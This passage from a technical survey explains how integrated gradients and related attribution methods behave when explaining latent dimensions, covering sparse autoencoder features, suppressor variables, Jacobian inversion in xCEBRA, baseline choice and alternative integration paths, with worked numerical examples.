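Pixels may be the wrong units for explaining an abstract direction. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used the concepts in an earlier layer of ResNet50 to explain those in a later one. They clustered embeddings from 50,000 photographs and used each cluster's centre as a concept vector. They then approximated every embedding in the earlier layer as a weighted sum of a few of that layer's concept vectors.

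Their method, generalized integrated gradients, treats those weights as the input features. It raises all the weights together from zero to their actual values and measures the later layer's projection onto the target concept vector. Each earlier concept's attribution is its weight multiplied by the average slope of the projection with respect to that weight. The attributions sum to the change in the projection only for the approximated embedding, because the part of the original embedding that the concept vectors leave out receives no attribution.

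To test the scores, Kim and colleagues removed or inserted concepts from the earlier layer one at a time and measured how the target concept changed. It changed much faster when they followed the order of the attributions than when they used a random order, at every pair of layers they tried. The test covered the five most important target concepts in each of 20 images. Comparison with a random order is a weak test, however. The method also doesn't name the clusters, so they chose names such as "bird chest" by looking at the closest image regions.

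Another approach is to design the network so that a concept's activation and its contribution to a class score both divide exactly among the pixels, as in *FaCT* (2025). The two kinds of map looked the same in the paper's experiments, although one shows how much each pixel contributes to the concept's activation and the other shows its contribution to the class score through that concept.

### Sparse autoencoder features

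Concept vectors require examples chosen by a person. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without them. It is a second autoencoder, which takes a network's embeddings as its input and has far more latent dimensions than they do, but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers call these dimensions features, though they are not input features. In Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, training minimises

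‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σₖ |zₖ|,

where h is the original embedding, ĥ is its reconstruction and z contains the new features.

The second term prevents the features from rotating freely. A rotation of 45 degrees can turn the features (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12), which raises the sum of absolute values from 3 to 4.24. This sum is useful as a training penalty because it depends on the axes, although the same dependence makes it a poor summary of attributions. The original embedding can still rotate, but the sparse autoencoder can produce the same features if its weights are rotated to match.

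People usually name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because the layers of an image transformer mix information from across the image. They instead attributed each activation to the input patches. One feature in CLIP, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on an empty patch of floor. They attributed this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the feature was active only when there was also a frowning face.

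They tested the attributions by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when patches were ordered by attribution than by activation. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, performed best, ahead of integrated gradients. They also examined the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that activated most strongly away from the evidence for them were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of those examined in layer 22. This count depends on their judgement of each map.

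Attribution to the input won't give every feature a name. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that a feature in a language model can help determine which positions attend to which others without corresponding to any recognisable word. Such a feature's meaning would lie in its effects. An analyst can also explain many features at once. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) weights the features of a clinical language model by importance and uses the chain rule to carry the result back to the input tokens.

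### Features that switch on abruptly

Integrated gradients can fail completeness on some sparse autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder calculates a score for every feature, keeps the k largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1, the feature of interest has a score of x, and the only other feature always scores 1. As x rises from 0 to 2, the feature's value stays at 0 until x passes 1, then jumps to 1 and climbs to 2. Its slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, even though the value rose by 2. The difference is the jump, which the gradients don't capture however many steps are used. Explaining the score before selection avoids the problem, because that score has no jump.

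Such jumps are common. Li (2026) set one feature in a small language model to zero and measured the effect on the next layer's features (*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*). In 84% of cases on the main pair of TopK autoencoders, this changed which features the next layer kept. Derivative-based predictions that kept the original selection had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.121. Selecting again also improved predictions that used integrated gradients.

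With a ReLU instead of TopK, features grow smoothly from zero, and those that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The version that selected again predicted the features better, but when Li put the predicted features back into the model, that version was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change.

Sparse features also depend on chance. Li trained several autoencoders on the same language model from different random weights and transferred the attributions between features from one autoencoder to another. Much of the attribution was lost when each autoencoder kept only the features it had selected itself. The lost attribution was on features just below the cutoff, which suggests that the autoencoders had learned similar features but selected different ones for the same text. Feature 12 in one sparse autoencoder therefore needn't match feature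 12 in another.

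## Whether attributions recover the factors behind the data

The attribution map for a latent dimension can be misleading even when the dimension has a clear meaning. Suppose a dimension exactly tracks a biological process in a cell. A biologist who asks for the genes behind it usually wants the genes that the process influences. Integrated gradients instead identifies the genes that the encoder used to infer how active the process was. These can be different genes, even if the encoder is perfect.

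### Reading versus generating

The hidden quantities that produced a dataset are its factors. In a simple case, two factors produce two input features:

x₁ = z₁
x₂ = z₁ + z₂.

An encoder that recovers both factors exactly computes

h₁ = x₁
h₂ = x₂ − x₁.

At the input (1, 3), the factors are 1 and 2. The table compares the integrated gradients from a zero baseline with the change in each input feature when a factor rises by one unit.

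| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions for h₁, which equals z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| True influence of z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions for h₂, which equals z₂ | −1 | 3 |
| True influence of z₂ | 0 | 1 |

The −1 correctly describes the encoder, which subtracts x₁ to remove z₁'s contribution to x₂, but z₂ never influences x₁. Conversely, x₂ gets zero in the row for h₁ because the encoder can compute h₁ without it, even though z₁ influences x₂.

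The slope of h₂ with respect to x₁ describes how h₂ changes when x₁ rises and x₂ stays fixed. In these data, that can only happen if z₁ rises and z₂ falls by the same amount, and the negative slope reflects that fall in z₂. To learn what z₂ influences, we need to change z₂ while holding z₁ fixed.

Inverting the encoder's Jacobian recovers which factors each input feature depends on. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). In the inverse, rows correspond to input features and columns to latent dimensions, so the first row correctly shows that x₁ changes with h₁ and not with h₂. This works because encoding data generated from the factors returns the same factors, so the Jacobians of generation and encoding are inverses of each other.

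The inverse contains slopes. In this linear example, multiplying them by the factors' values gives the factors' contributions, which split x₂'s value of 3 into 1 from z₁ and 2 from z₂.

### Suppressor variables

If z₁ and z₂ are independent, x₁ alone contains no information about z₂, yet the encoder needs it to recover z₂. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so both channels get weights of the same size.

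Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, only the first channel differs between two experimental conditions, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The first channel alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and the weighted combination at 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each channel a pattern. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good filter. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter. For linear models, they convert the filters W into patterns A with the formula

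A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹,

where Σₓ contains the covariances of the channels and Σₛ those of the extracted signals. For a single signal, this is each channel's covariance with the signal, divided by the signal's variance. For h₂ in the two-input example, independent factors give a pattern of (0, 1), as they should.

When there are as many signals as channels, the formula gives the same result as inverting the Jacobian, even if the factors are correlated. It is less reliable when applied to one signal at a time. If z₁ and z₂ have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the pattern for h₂ alone is (0.5, 1.5). Here x₁ contains information about z₂, although z₂ doesn't influence it. Similarly, a marker gene could correlate with a process that has no effect on it.

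Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, showed that integrated gradients assigns importance to suppressors in a classification problem with correlated noise. The best classifier's weight for the suppressor is −c × s₁/s₂ times its weight for the informative feature, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the informative feature and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are almost equal in size. Because the classifier is linear, each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. Their printed formula uses squared values instead, but the suppressor's attribution is generally nonzero either way. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, also assigned importance to the suppressor.

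The methods that gave the suppressor zero all used statistics from the training data. A method that uses only the function computed for h₂ can't do this reliably. Suppose a second dataset has x₁ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ = z₁. The difference x₂ − x₁ still equals z₂, so the attributions at (1, 3) are still (−1, 3), but now z₂ influences x₁ and not x₂. Inverting the Jacobian distinguishes the two datasets because it also uses the other latent dimension. To recover z₁, an encoder must use x₁ in the first dataset and x₂ in the second.

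Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, crediting a suppressor is a mistake. But an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the heartbeat sensor failed needs to see that sensor's score, because the network's output depends on the sensor.

### Suppressors in nonlinear models

With a nonlinear model, the pattern can differ from one input to another. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor, d:

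x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d.

The label depends on the sign of s₁s₂, and a model can compute this product exactly as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If the signals are 2 and 1 and the distractor is 1, the input is (3, 0, 1) and the product is 2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives (1.5, 0, 0.5). The suppressor x₃ gets a quarter of the total, while x₂, which carries one of the signals, gets nothing because its value here equals the baseline.

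PatternLocal first approximates the model near the input by a weighted sum, then measures how each feature varies with that sum among nearby training examples. Here the weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1), and the covariance of x₃ with the sum is the variance of d times 1 − 2 + 1, which is zero. PatternLocal also produced fewer false positives than competing methods on a benchmark of synthetic images.

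Gjølbye and colleagues say the suppressor's score is zero for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so the pattern becomes proportional to the original weights and the suppressor again receives a nonzero score. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to capture how the features vary together, yet narrow enough for the weighted sum to approximate the model.

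### How xCEBRA inverts an encoder

Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, developed a method called xCEBRA for neural recordings. They want to know which neurons are connected to which factors, such as an animal's position. Inverting the Jacobian answers this only if the latent dimensions match the factors. Suppose that an encoder for the original two-input example mixes them:

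k₁ = z₁ + z₂ = x₂
k₂ = z₂ − z₁ = x₂ − 2x₁.

The inverse now has the rows (½, −½) and (1, 0). It correctly shows how the inputs depend on k₁ and k₂, but we can't infer anything about z₁ or z₂ from its zero. The encoder has lost no information, so only additional assumptions can rule this encoder out.

A model is identifiable if training can recover the true factors up to a stated, limited ambiguity. Nonlinear models generally aren't identifiable without extra information, and xCEBRA gets that information from time. Schneider and colleagues assume that each factor's next value depends only on its own current value, through a measure of similarity between the two. A factor can have several dimensions, as position does. In their model, the recorded activity is a noise-free function g of the factors, and different factor values always produce different activity. Some factors may correspond one-to-one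 to observed variables.

Training is contrastive, as in the earlier method CEBRA. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to moments that belong together, such as those close in time or those when the animal was in similar places, and dissimilar embeddings to other pairs. With unlimited data, the best embedding reproduces how likely one moment is to be paired with another. Under the assumptions, this likelihood depends on the similarity between the factors, so the embedding can differ from the factors only by a linear map.

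There is no decoder to differentiate, so Schneider and colleagues invert the encoder's Jacobian J and use the result as the attribution map. A recording usually has more neurons than factors, which means that J isn't square and has no ordinary inverse. They use the pseudo-inverse,

J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹,

which gives the correct map only if the encoder's slopes are as small as possible. For example, suppose that two of three neurons carry the same factor:

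x₁ = z₁
x₂ = z₂
x₃ = z₁.

An encoder that computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ + x₁ − x₃ recovers both factors exactly, because x₁ and x₃ are always equal. But the pseudo-inverse's column for h₂ is (0, ½, −½), which wrongly connects z₂ to x₃.

To prevent this, xCEBRA adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. This sum is 4 for the encoder above. The encoder h₁ = (x₁ + x₃)/2, h₂ = x₂ has a sum of 1.5, the smallest that still allows exact recovery. The pseudo-inverse of its Jacobian has columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are the true influences.

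The penalty also improves integrated gradients here, changing the attributions for h₂ at the input (1, 2, 1) from (1, 2, −1) to (0, 2, 0). But the penalty can't help in the earlier two-input example, because h₂ = x₂ − x₁ is the only way to recover z₂ there.

### What the theorem guarantees

The identifiability theorem shows that, at the exact minimum of the training objective with unlimited data, the pseudo-inverse is

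J⁺ = J_g B⁻¹.

Here J_g contains the true influences of the factors on the neurons. B is block-diagonal, so it can mix dimensions within a factor but not across factors. If a factor does not influence a neuron, all the entries that connect them in the pseudo-inverse are therefore zero. The theorem also requires the embedding to have the right number of dimensions.

The guarantee covers whole factors, not single latent dimensions. Suppose a neuron responds to an animal's east-west position but not to its north-south position. Its row in J_g for these two coordinates is (1, 0). If training rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, the row becomes (1, −1)/√2, which has no zero. Schneider and colleagues define identifiable maps by comparing individual entries, but their proof supports this only when every factor has a single dimension.

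The theorem also guarantees only where the zeros are. The sizes and signs of the other entries can change with B, so a larger entry doesn't necessarily mean a stronger influence.

An embedding that leaves out a factor can create false connections. If the encoder for the two-input example has only one dimension, h = x₂ − x₁, its pseudo-inverse is (−½, ½). This wrongly connects z₂ to x₁, and no penalty can change it. Noise shared between neurons could have the same effect, because it acts like an omitted factor. Haufe and colleagues' formula uses the data's covariances, so it avoids the error if the omitted factor is independent of z₂.

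Retraining the encoder doesn't test these assumptions about how the data arose. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), which introduced CEBRA, distinguishes consistency between training runs from recovery of the true factors. Consistency doesn't require strong assumptions of this kind, so several runs can agree on an embedding that doesn't match the factors.

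### Tests on synthetic and neural data

Schneider and colleagues tested the maps on ten synthetic datasets with four to nine latent dimensions, for which they knew the true connections. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%.

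The two-input example has three true connections and one absent one. The absolute integrated gradients are 1, 0 and 3 for the true connections and 1 for the absent one. One true connection therefore ties with the absent one, one ranks below it and one ranks above it, which gives a score of 50. Although the encoder is perfect, its attributions identify the connections no better than guessing, while the inverted Jacobian scores 100.

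For factors that weren't observed during training, the results on the synthetic datasets were:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 77.5 | 86.8 |
| Inverted gradient | 84.2 | 99.2 |

The penalty alone added 9.3 points and inversion alone added 6.7, but together they added 21.7. This fits the theory, since the pseudo-inverse is guaranteed to work only with the penalty.

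Inversion made little difference on simulated neural recordings, where the plain gradient and the inverted gradient both scored close to 100. We would expect this if each neuron depended on a single factor, because a penalised encoder would then not have to subtract one neuron's activity from another's. Integrated gradients did worse, possibly because it averages slopes along the line from the baseline. That line can pass through patterns of activity that never occur in the data, and the theorem does not cover the slopes there.

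The method has also been applied to recordings from 128 real grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Nobody knows the true connections of these cells, so the result can't be scored in the same way.

### Later work

More recent theorems give conditions under which each latent dimension can be recovered separately. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) uses a training criterion based on the Jacobian, while *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) relies on changes in the data's behaviour over time. Under each paper's assumptions, the learned dimensions match the true ones except for their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one separately. This would remove the problem with the rotated coordinates, because rescaling a dimension can't turn a zero slope into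 a nonzero one.

Another approach learns the influences directly with a decoder. Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, first train an encoder to identify the factors from their behaviour over time. They then freeze it and fit a decoder that adds up a separate function of each latent dimension:

x̂ = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + b.

The influence of dimension j on input feature i is the change in fⱼ's output for that feature as zⱼ goes from −1 to 1, ignoring the sign. A penalty encourages each dimension to influence only a few features.

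A test of this approach used simulations of a small RNA molecule that folds into a hairpin, with 28 measurements describing its 14 nucleotides. The latent dimension that differed most between the folded and unfolded states mainly influenced measurements from the flexible loop at the hairpin's tip. With an earlier method that used an ordinary decoder, the corresponding dimension influenced measurements across the whole molecule.

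This decoder can miss influences that depend on a combination of factors. If x₁ = z₁z₂ and the factors are independent with a mean of zero, then x₁ averages zero at every value of either factor. The best separate functions are therefore flat, and the decoder shows no connection between x₁ and either factor. Fan and colleagues prove that their approach finds the correct average effect of each factor, given unlimited data and independent factors. They do not yet have a guarantee for the penalty they use on a finite dataset.

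## Baselines, paths and numerical noise

The attributions for a latent dimension depend on the encoder and the data, but also on the analyst's choice of baseline, path from the baseline to the input, and number of points at which to compute gradients. For example, if h₁ = x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (1, 1). The baseline (1, 1) gives (1, 0), because only x₁ changes between the baseline and the input. Both answers are correct, since the first divides up a rise in h₁ from 0 to 2 and the second a rise from 1 to 2.

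### Why zero isn't neutral

A rough rule for classifiers is to choose a baseline with a class score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the baseline should contain no signal. Someone could make a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the change instead of the elephant.

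The zero point of a latent dimension is arbitrary, so the dimension has no value comparable to a class score near zero, which means little evidence for the class. An empty input, such as a black image or a zero vector, also rarely has an embedding of zero, because the biases in the encoder's layers still contribute.

Searching for an input whose embedding is zero may not give a unique baseline either, since many inputs can have that embedding. In the small encoder, every baseline (0, b) with b ≥ 0 has the embedding (0, 0). The attributions for h₁ at (2, 1) are (1 + b, 1 − b), which is (1, 1) for b = 0, (2, 0) for b = 1 and (3, −1) for b = 2.

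An autoencoder can supply a reasonable baseline. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) studied a network that predicts which segments of a gene, called exons, a tissue keeps in its RNA. Some of its inputs are exon lengths, so an all-zero input makes no biological sense. One of their alternatives is to decode a latent vector of zeros and use the result as the baseline. In a variational autoencoder, training pulls the embeddings towards a distribution centred on zero, so the decoded vector should be a fairly ordinary input. The analyst should still encode it again to check how close to zero it lands.

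In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) explain the entropy of a classifier's predictions instead of a class score. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes and zero when one class has it all. For the baseline, they search an autoencoder's latent space for an image that resembles the original but whose prediction has almost no entropy. Because the search covers only decoded images, it is less likely to end at an adversarial one. The same search could find an input with any chosen value of the latent dimension being explained, but the analyst would have to justify that value.

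### Features that match the baseline

With integrated gradients, a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With the baseline (1, 1), the rows for h₁ and h₂ are both (1, 0), so the column for x₂ is zero even though x₂ affects both latent dimensions. A feature must therefore differ from its baseline value before a column of zeros suggests that the encoder ignores it.

Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird. With a black baseline, the bird's black pixels get no credit. Averaging the results from a black and a white baseline avoids this, since every pixel differs from at least one of them. The same problem arises in gene-expression data if an encoder places a cell partly by the absence of a marker gene, because that gene gets no credit with a baseline of zero activity.

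### Choosing a comparison

Since no baseline is neutral, it is better to choose one by deciding what to compare the input with.

| Baseline | What the attributions explain | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | The shift from a blank input | Blank features get no credit |
| Average input | The effect of departing from the average | The average may resemble no real input |
| Blurred copy of the input | The effect of adding fine detail to the coarse layout | Each input has its own baseline, so totals are hard to compare |
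| Inputs sampled from the data | The coordinate's distance from its average over the data | The result depends on the sample |
| Members of another group | The coordinate's distance from that group's average | The result depends on the group |

The same numbers can represent different baselines. For raw gene counts, a vector of zeros represents a cell with no gene activity. After an analyst standardises each gene to a mean of zero, the same vector represents the average cell.

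Expected gradients, a method from 2021, averages attributions over baselines sampled from the data. This can give different attributions from using the average input as the baseline. Suppose the data consist of two patients, (1, 3) and (3, 0). Their average is (2, 1.5), and from that baseline the attributions for h₁ at (2, 1) are (0, −1). Using each patient as the baseline gives (2, −3) and (−0.5, 2.5), which average to (0.75, −0.25). The totals differ because h₁ is 3 for the average patient, while the average of h₁ over the two patients is 1.5.

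Expected gradients suits latent dimensions because people usually read an embedding by comparing it with other embeddings. Completeness then means that the attributions sum to the difference between the input's output and the average output over the baselines, as in Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues' study of fluid flow, so they explain why the input is above or below that average. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the other axioms carry over with similar adjustments. For example, two symmetric features receive equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. A program can draw a new baseline and a new point on the path for each gradient, which saves computation but adds sampling error to the completeness gap.

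Using a specific group as the baseline makes the comparison more specific. Jha and colleagues explained images of the digit 5 using the median image of a 3 as the baseline. The attributions highlighted pixels at the top left that should be dark in a 5, and pixels at the top right and bottom left that should be empty. With a blank baseline, those empty pixels would have received no attribution. The equivalent for an encoder would be to explain why one cell type differs from another along a latent dimension.

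### Unfamiliar inputs and rough gradients

Even with a good baseline, the path can pass through unrealistic inputs. A straight path from a black image to a photograph passes through darkened photographs, and one between two photographs passes through double exposures. Few training sets contain such images, so training does little to control how the encoder responds to them, but their gradients count as much as those at the real input. Jha and colleagues note that a straight line can easily leave the region of realistic inputs if the data lie near a curved surface.

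Gradients can also change sharply over tiny distances. Suppose that training leaves a faint ripple on h₁:

h₁ = x₁x₂ + 0.01 × sin(100(x₁ − 2x₂)).

The ripple never changes h₁ by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), x₁ − 2x₂ is always zero, so the slopes stay at 1 and −2 and do not cancel along the path. The ripple therefore changes the attributions from (1, 1) to (3, −1). If we move the input to (2, 1.05), they become (0.94, 1.16).

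More steps wouldn't help, because (3, −1) is already the exact integral. Its components sum to the correct total, so the completeness gap is zero. Numerical error comes from approximating the integral, whereas this noise comes from the function itself. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) argue that such roughness comes from ordinary training, which penalises wrong outputs but not erratic input gradients.

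One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input. This would remove most of the ripple's effect, but each copy needs its own set of gradients.

### Earlier alternative paths

Other remedies replace the straight path from baseline to input. Blur Integrated Gradients, from 2020, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid places where the output changes erratically. Manifold methods are designed to keep the path close to realistic data. Jha and colleagues draw a straight line between two embeddings and decode the points along it, or step between neighbouring examples in the dataset. Perez and colleagues also decode a line in latent space, then add a short straight stretch from the decoded image to the original, because the decoder doesn't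 reproduce the original exactly.

A drawback of using a decoded path to explain an encoder is that the map also depends on the decoder. The bent paths can also be slow. Myana and colleagues found that each step of the blur method took about six times as long as a step of ordinary integrated gradients, and each guided step about twenty times as long. The points on a guided path can't be computed in parallel because each one depends on the one before.

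### Spectral Integrated Gradients

A method from May 2026 builds the path from the image itself. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between the input and the baseline as a table of numbers, one table per colour channel. Singular value decomposition writes each table as a sum of simple patterns,

x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

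where each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and σᵢ measures its strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns tend to contain the broad layout and the weakest ones the fine texture and noise. The path introduces the strong patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω. With the recommended ω of 0.4, the strongest pattern grows between α = 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very weakest between 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 restores the straight line.

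Kim and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets with three classifiers each. They added pixels in order of attribution, then removed them in the same order, and tracked the probability of the class. Their score is the area under the curve for adding pixels minus the area under the curve for removing them. The spectral path scored highest in seven of the nine combinations and took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet18, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.312 for the blur method and 0.159 for the straight line. Two manifold methods, which stay near realistic images, scored 0.150 and 0.160, showing no clear benefit over the straight line.

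Much of the gain depends on the baseline, however. A separate test on 500 ImageNet images gave these scores:

| | Black | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided path | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing only the baseline, from black to blurred, nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients and reduced the spectral path's lead from 0.19 to 0.01.

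Kim and colleagues' method keeps completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, because its path doesn't depend on the network. They say it preserves all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients, but their proof of symmetry covers only flips and rotations of the whole image. In a 2-by-2 image, suppose every pixel has a brightness of 1 except the bottom-right one, which is 0. With a black baseline, the top-left pixel is at 1.16 when α = 0.4, while the top-right pixel is at 0.74, although both end at 1. The method can therefore give these two pixels different attributions even if the network treats them alike.

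The bottom-right pixel rises to 0.41 along the path and then returns to 0. If the output is the product of the top-left and bottom-right pixels, the bottom-right pixel gets an attribution of about −0.22, even though its input and baseline values are both 0 and raising either pixel never lowers the output. This violates non-decreasing positivity, one of the added axioms that single out averages of monotone paths.

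The tests covered only class probabilities, not embeddings. When Kim and colleagues explained the raw class scores, which are unbounded like many latent dimensions, the average result fell by 0.13 from about 0.40. For a list of gene measurements, the method changes nothing, because a single column of numbers contains only one pattern and the path is therefore the ordinary straight line.

### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

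The November 2026 method of Myana and colleagues usually keeps the straight line but divides the credit differently. At each step, it takes the whole change in the output and gives feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the slope for that feature. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A small τ gives nearly everything to the feature with the steepest slope, and a very large τ gives every feature the same amount. Between these extremes, an erratic slope has a limited effect on the map. Myana and colleagues prove that their bound on the disturbance passing through the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. They recommend τ = 3 on the basis of experiments.

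With τ = 3, the small encoder's attributions at (2, 1) are (0.76, 1.24) for h₁, compared with (1, 1) from integrated gradients. For h₂ they are (0.5, 0.5) instead of (2, −1). The slopes for h₂ are 1 and −1, and squaring them removes the sign, so x₂ gets positive credit for a rise that it reduced. A signed variant gives (0.5, −0.5), but these no longer sum to 1, the change in h₂.

Features with no effect also get credit, because exp(0) is 1. If we add a third input that doesn't affect the encoder's output, it receives 26% of the change in h₂, which violates the dummy axiom. Linearity fails too, which is a serious problem for latent dimensions because their units are arbitrary. Multiplying h₁ by 10 should multiply its attributions by 10, but it changes them from (0.76, 1.24) to (0.14, 19.86). An analyst would have to standardise the latent dimensions or choose a separate τ for each.

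| Axiom | Integrated gradients | Spectral | Entropy-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry between two features | Yes | No | Yes |

Sensitivity can fail in the last column when a feature has a small weight while the output rises and a large weight while the output falls, because the two contributions can cancel.

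The method mainly improved stability and the match to object outlines. On six ImageNet classifiers, it ranked pixels about as well as the best competitor, with an average lead of 0.44%. Its maps overlapped with the outlined objects about 28% better than the next-best method's, and on average they were about 55 times as stable under small changes to the input. Each step took about 25% longer than with integrated gradients.

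The stability figures need care because spreading the output over every pixel makes all the scores small. On the classifier ResNet101, the largest change in the map was about 8,000 times smaller than with integrated gradients, but only about 28 times smaller relative to the size of the scores. A perfectly even map would be extremely stable but give an analyst no information, and Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a high temperature makes it harder to distinguish informative features from uninformative ones. Their method, like the spectral method, has been tried only on class scores.

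### Tokens and other discrete inputs

Because text is discrete, the points on a path from a baseline vector to a token's vector generally don't correspond to any token. The usual baseline, the zero vector, isn't a token either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the limit of unimportance. A padding token is a valid input, but its embedding may not be neutral.

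The intermediate values along the path can determine the attributions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ record whether a patient has each of two mutations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An encoder that computes x₁x₂ and another that computes x₁²x₂ agree for every possible patient. For a patient with both mutations and a baseline with neither, integrated gradients gives (½, ½) for the first encoder and (⅔, ⅓) for the second. The results differ only because the path passes through values between 0 and 1, which no patient can have. Shapley values with the same baseline give (½, ½) for both encoders because they use only combinations of 0s and 1s.

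The coarse-to-fine path offers little help with text. Kim and colleagues applied it to the table of token vectors in four sentiment classification tests. With ω at 0.4, it did worse than integrated gradients in three. In one test, the score fell from 0.272 to 0.223 and recovered only when they raised ω to 0.9, which makes the path almost straight. The strongest patterns in such a table needn't correspond to the main meaning of a sentence.

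### What to report with a map

A row of attributions should come with the baseline, the latent dimension's value there, the number of steps, the summation rule and the completeness gap for that dimension. Here is such a record for the small encoder at (2, 1), with gradients taken at the end of each step:

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Value at the input | 2 | 1 |
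| Attributions with 5 steps | (1.2, 1.2), gap −0.4 | (2, −1), gap 0 |
| Attributions with 200 steps | (1.005, 1.005), gap −0.01 | (2, −1), gap 0 |
| Attributions from (0, 0.1), 200 steps | (1.10, 0.90) | (1.82, −0.82) |

When a latent dimension hardly changes between the baseline and the input, even a negligible error can exceed the total change, so it is better to divide the gap by the dimension's standard deviation over the dataset than to express it as a percentage. The weights in the entropy-regularized method sum to 1 at every step, so, as with *IG-Lens*, the gap can't reveal errors, and the analyst has to check for them by doubling the number of steps.

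The last row of the table shows whether a slightly different baseline gives similar attributions. For h₁, they barely change. With the ripple added, the same change of baseline moves them from (3, −1) to about (1.19, 0.82), which reveals noise that did not show up in the completeness gap.

The choice of baseline matters more for some networks than for others, so a check on one encoder doesn't carry over to another. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines on two classifiers. Plain colours gave similar results to black on most measures. But replacing black with random noise cut the overlap with the outlined objects by three quarters on one classifier and hardly changed it on the other.

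Attributions from different baselines can disagree without anything being wrong. Two random samples from the same dataset should give similar attributions, because they represent the same comparison. A blank input and a sample of other patients represent different comparisons, so if their maps disagree, an analyst should report both and say what each one compares.

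## Tests of the maps and impossibility results

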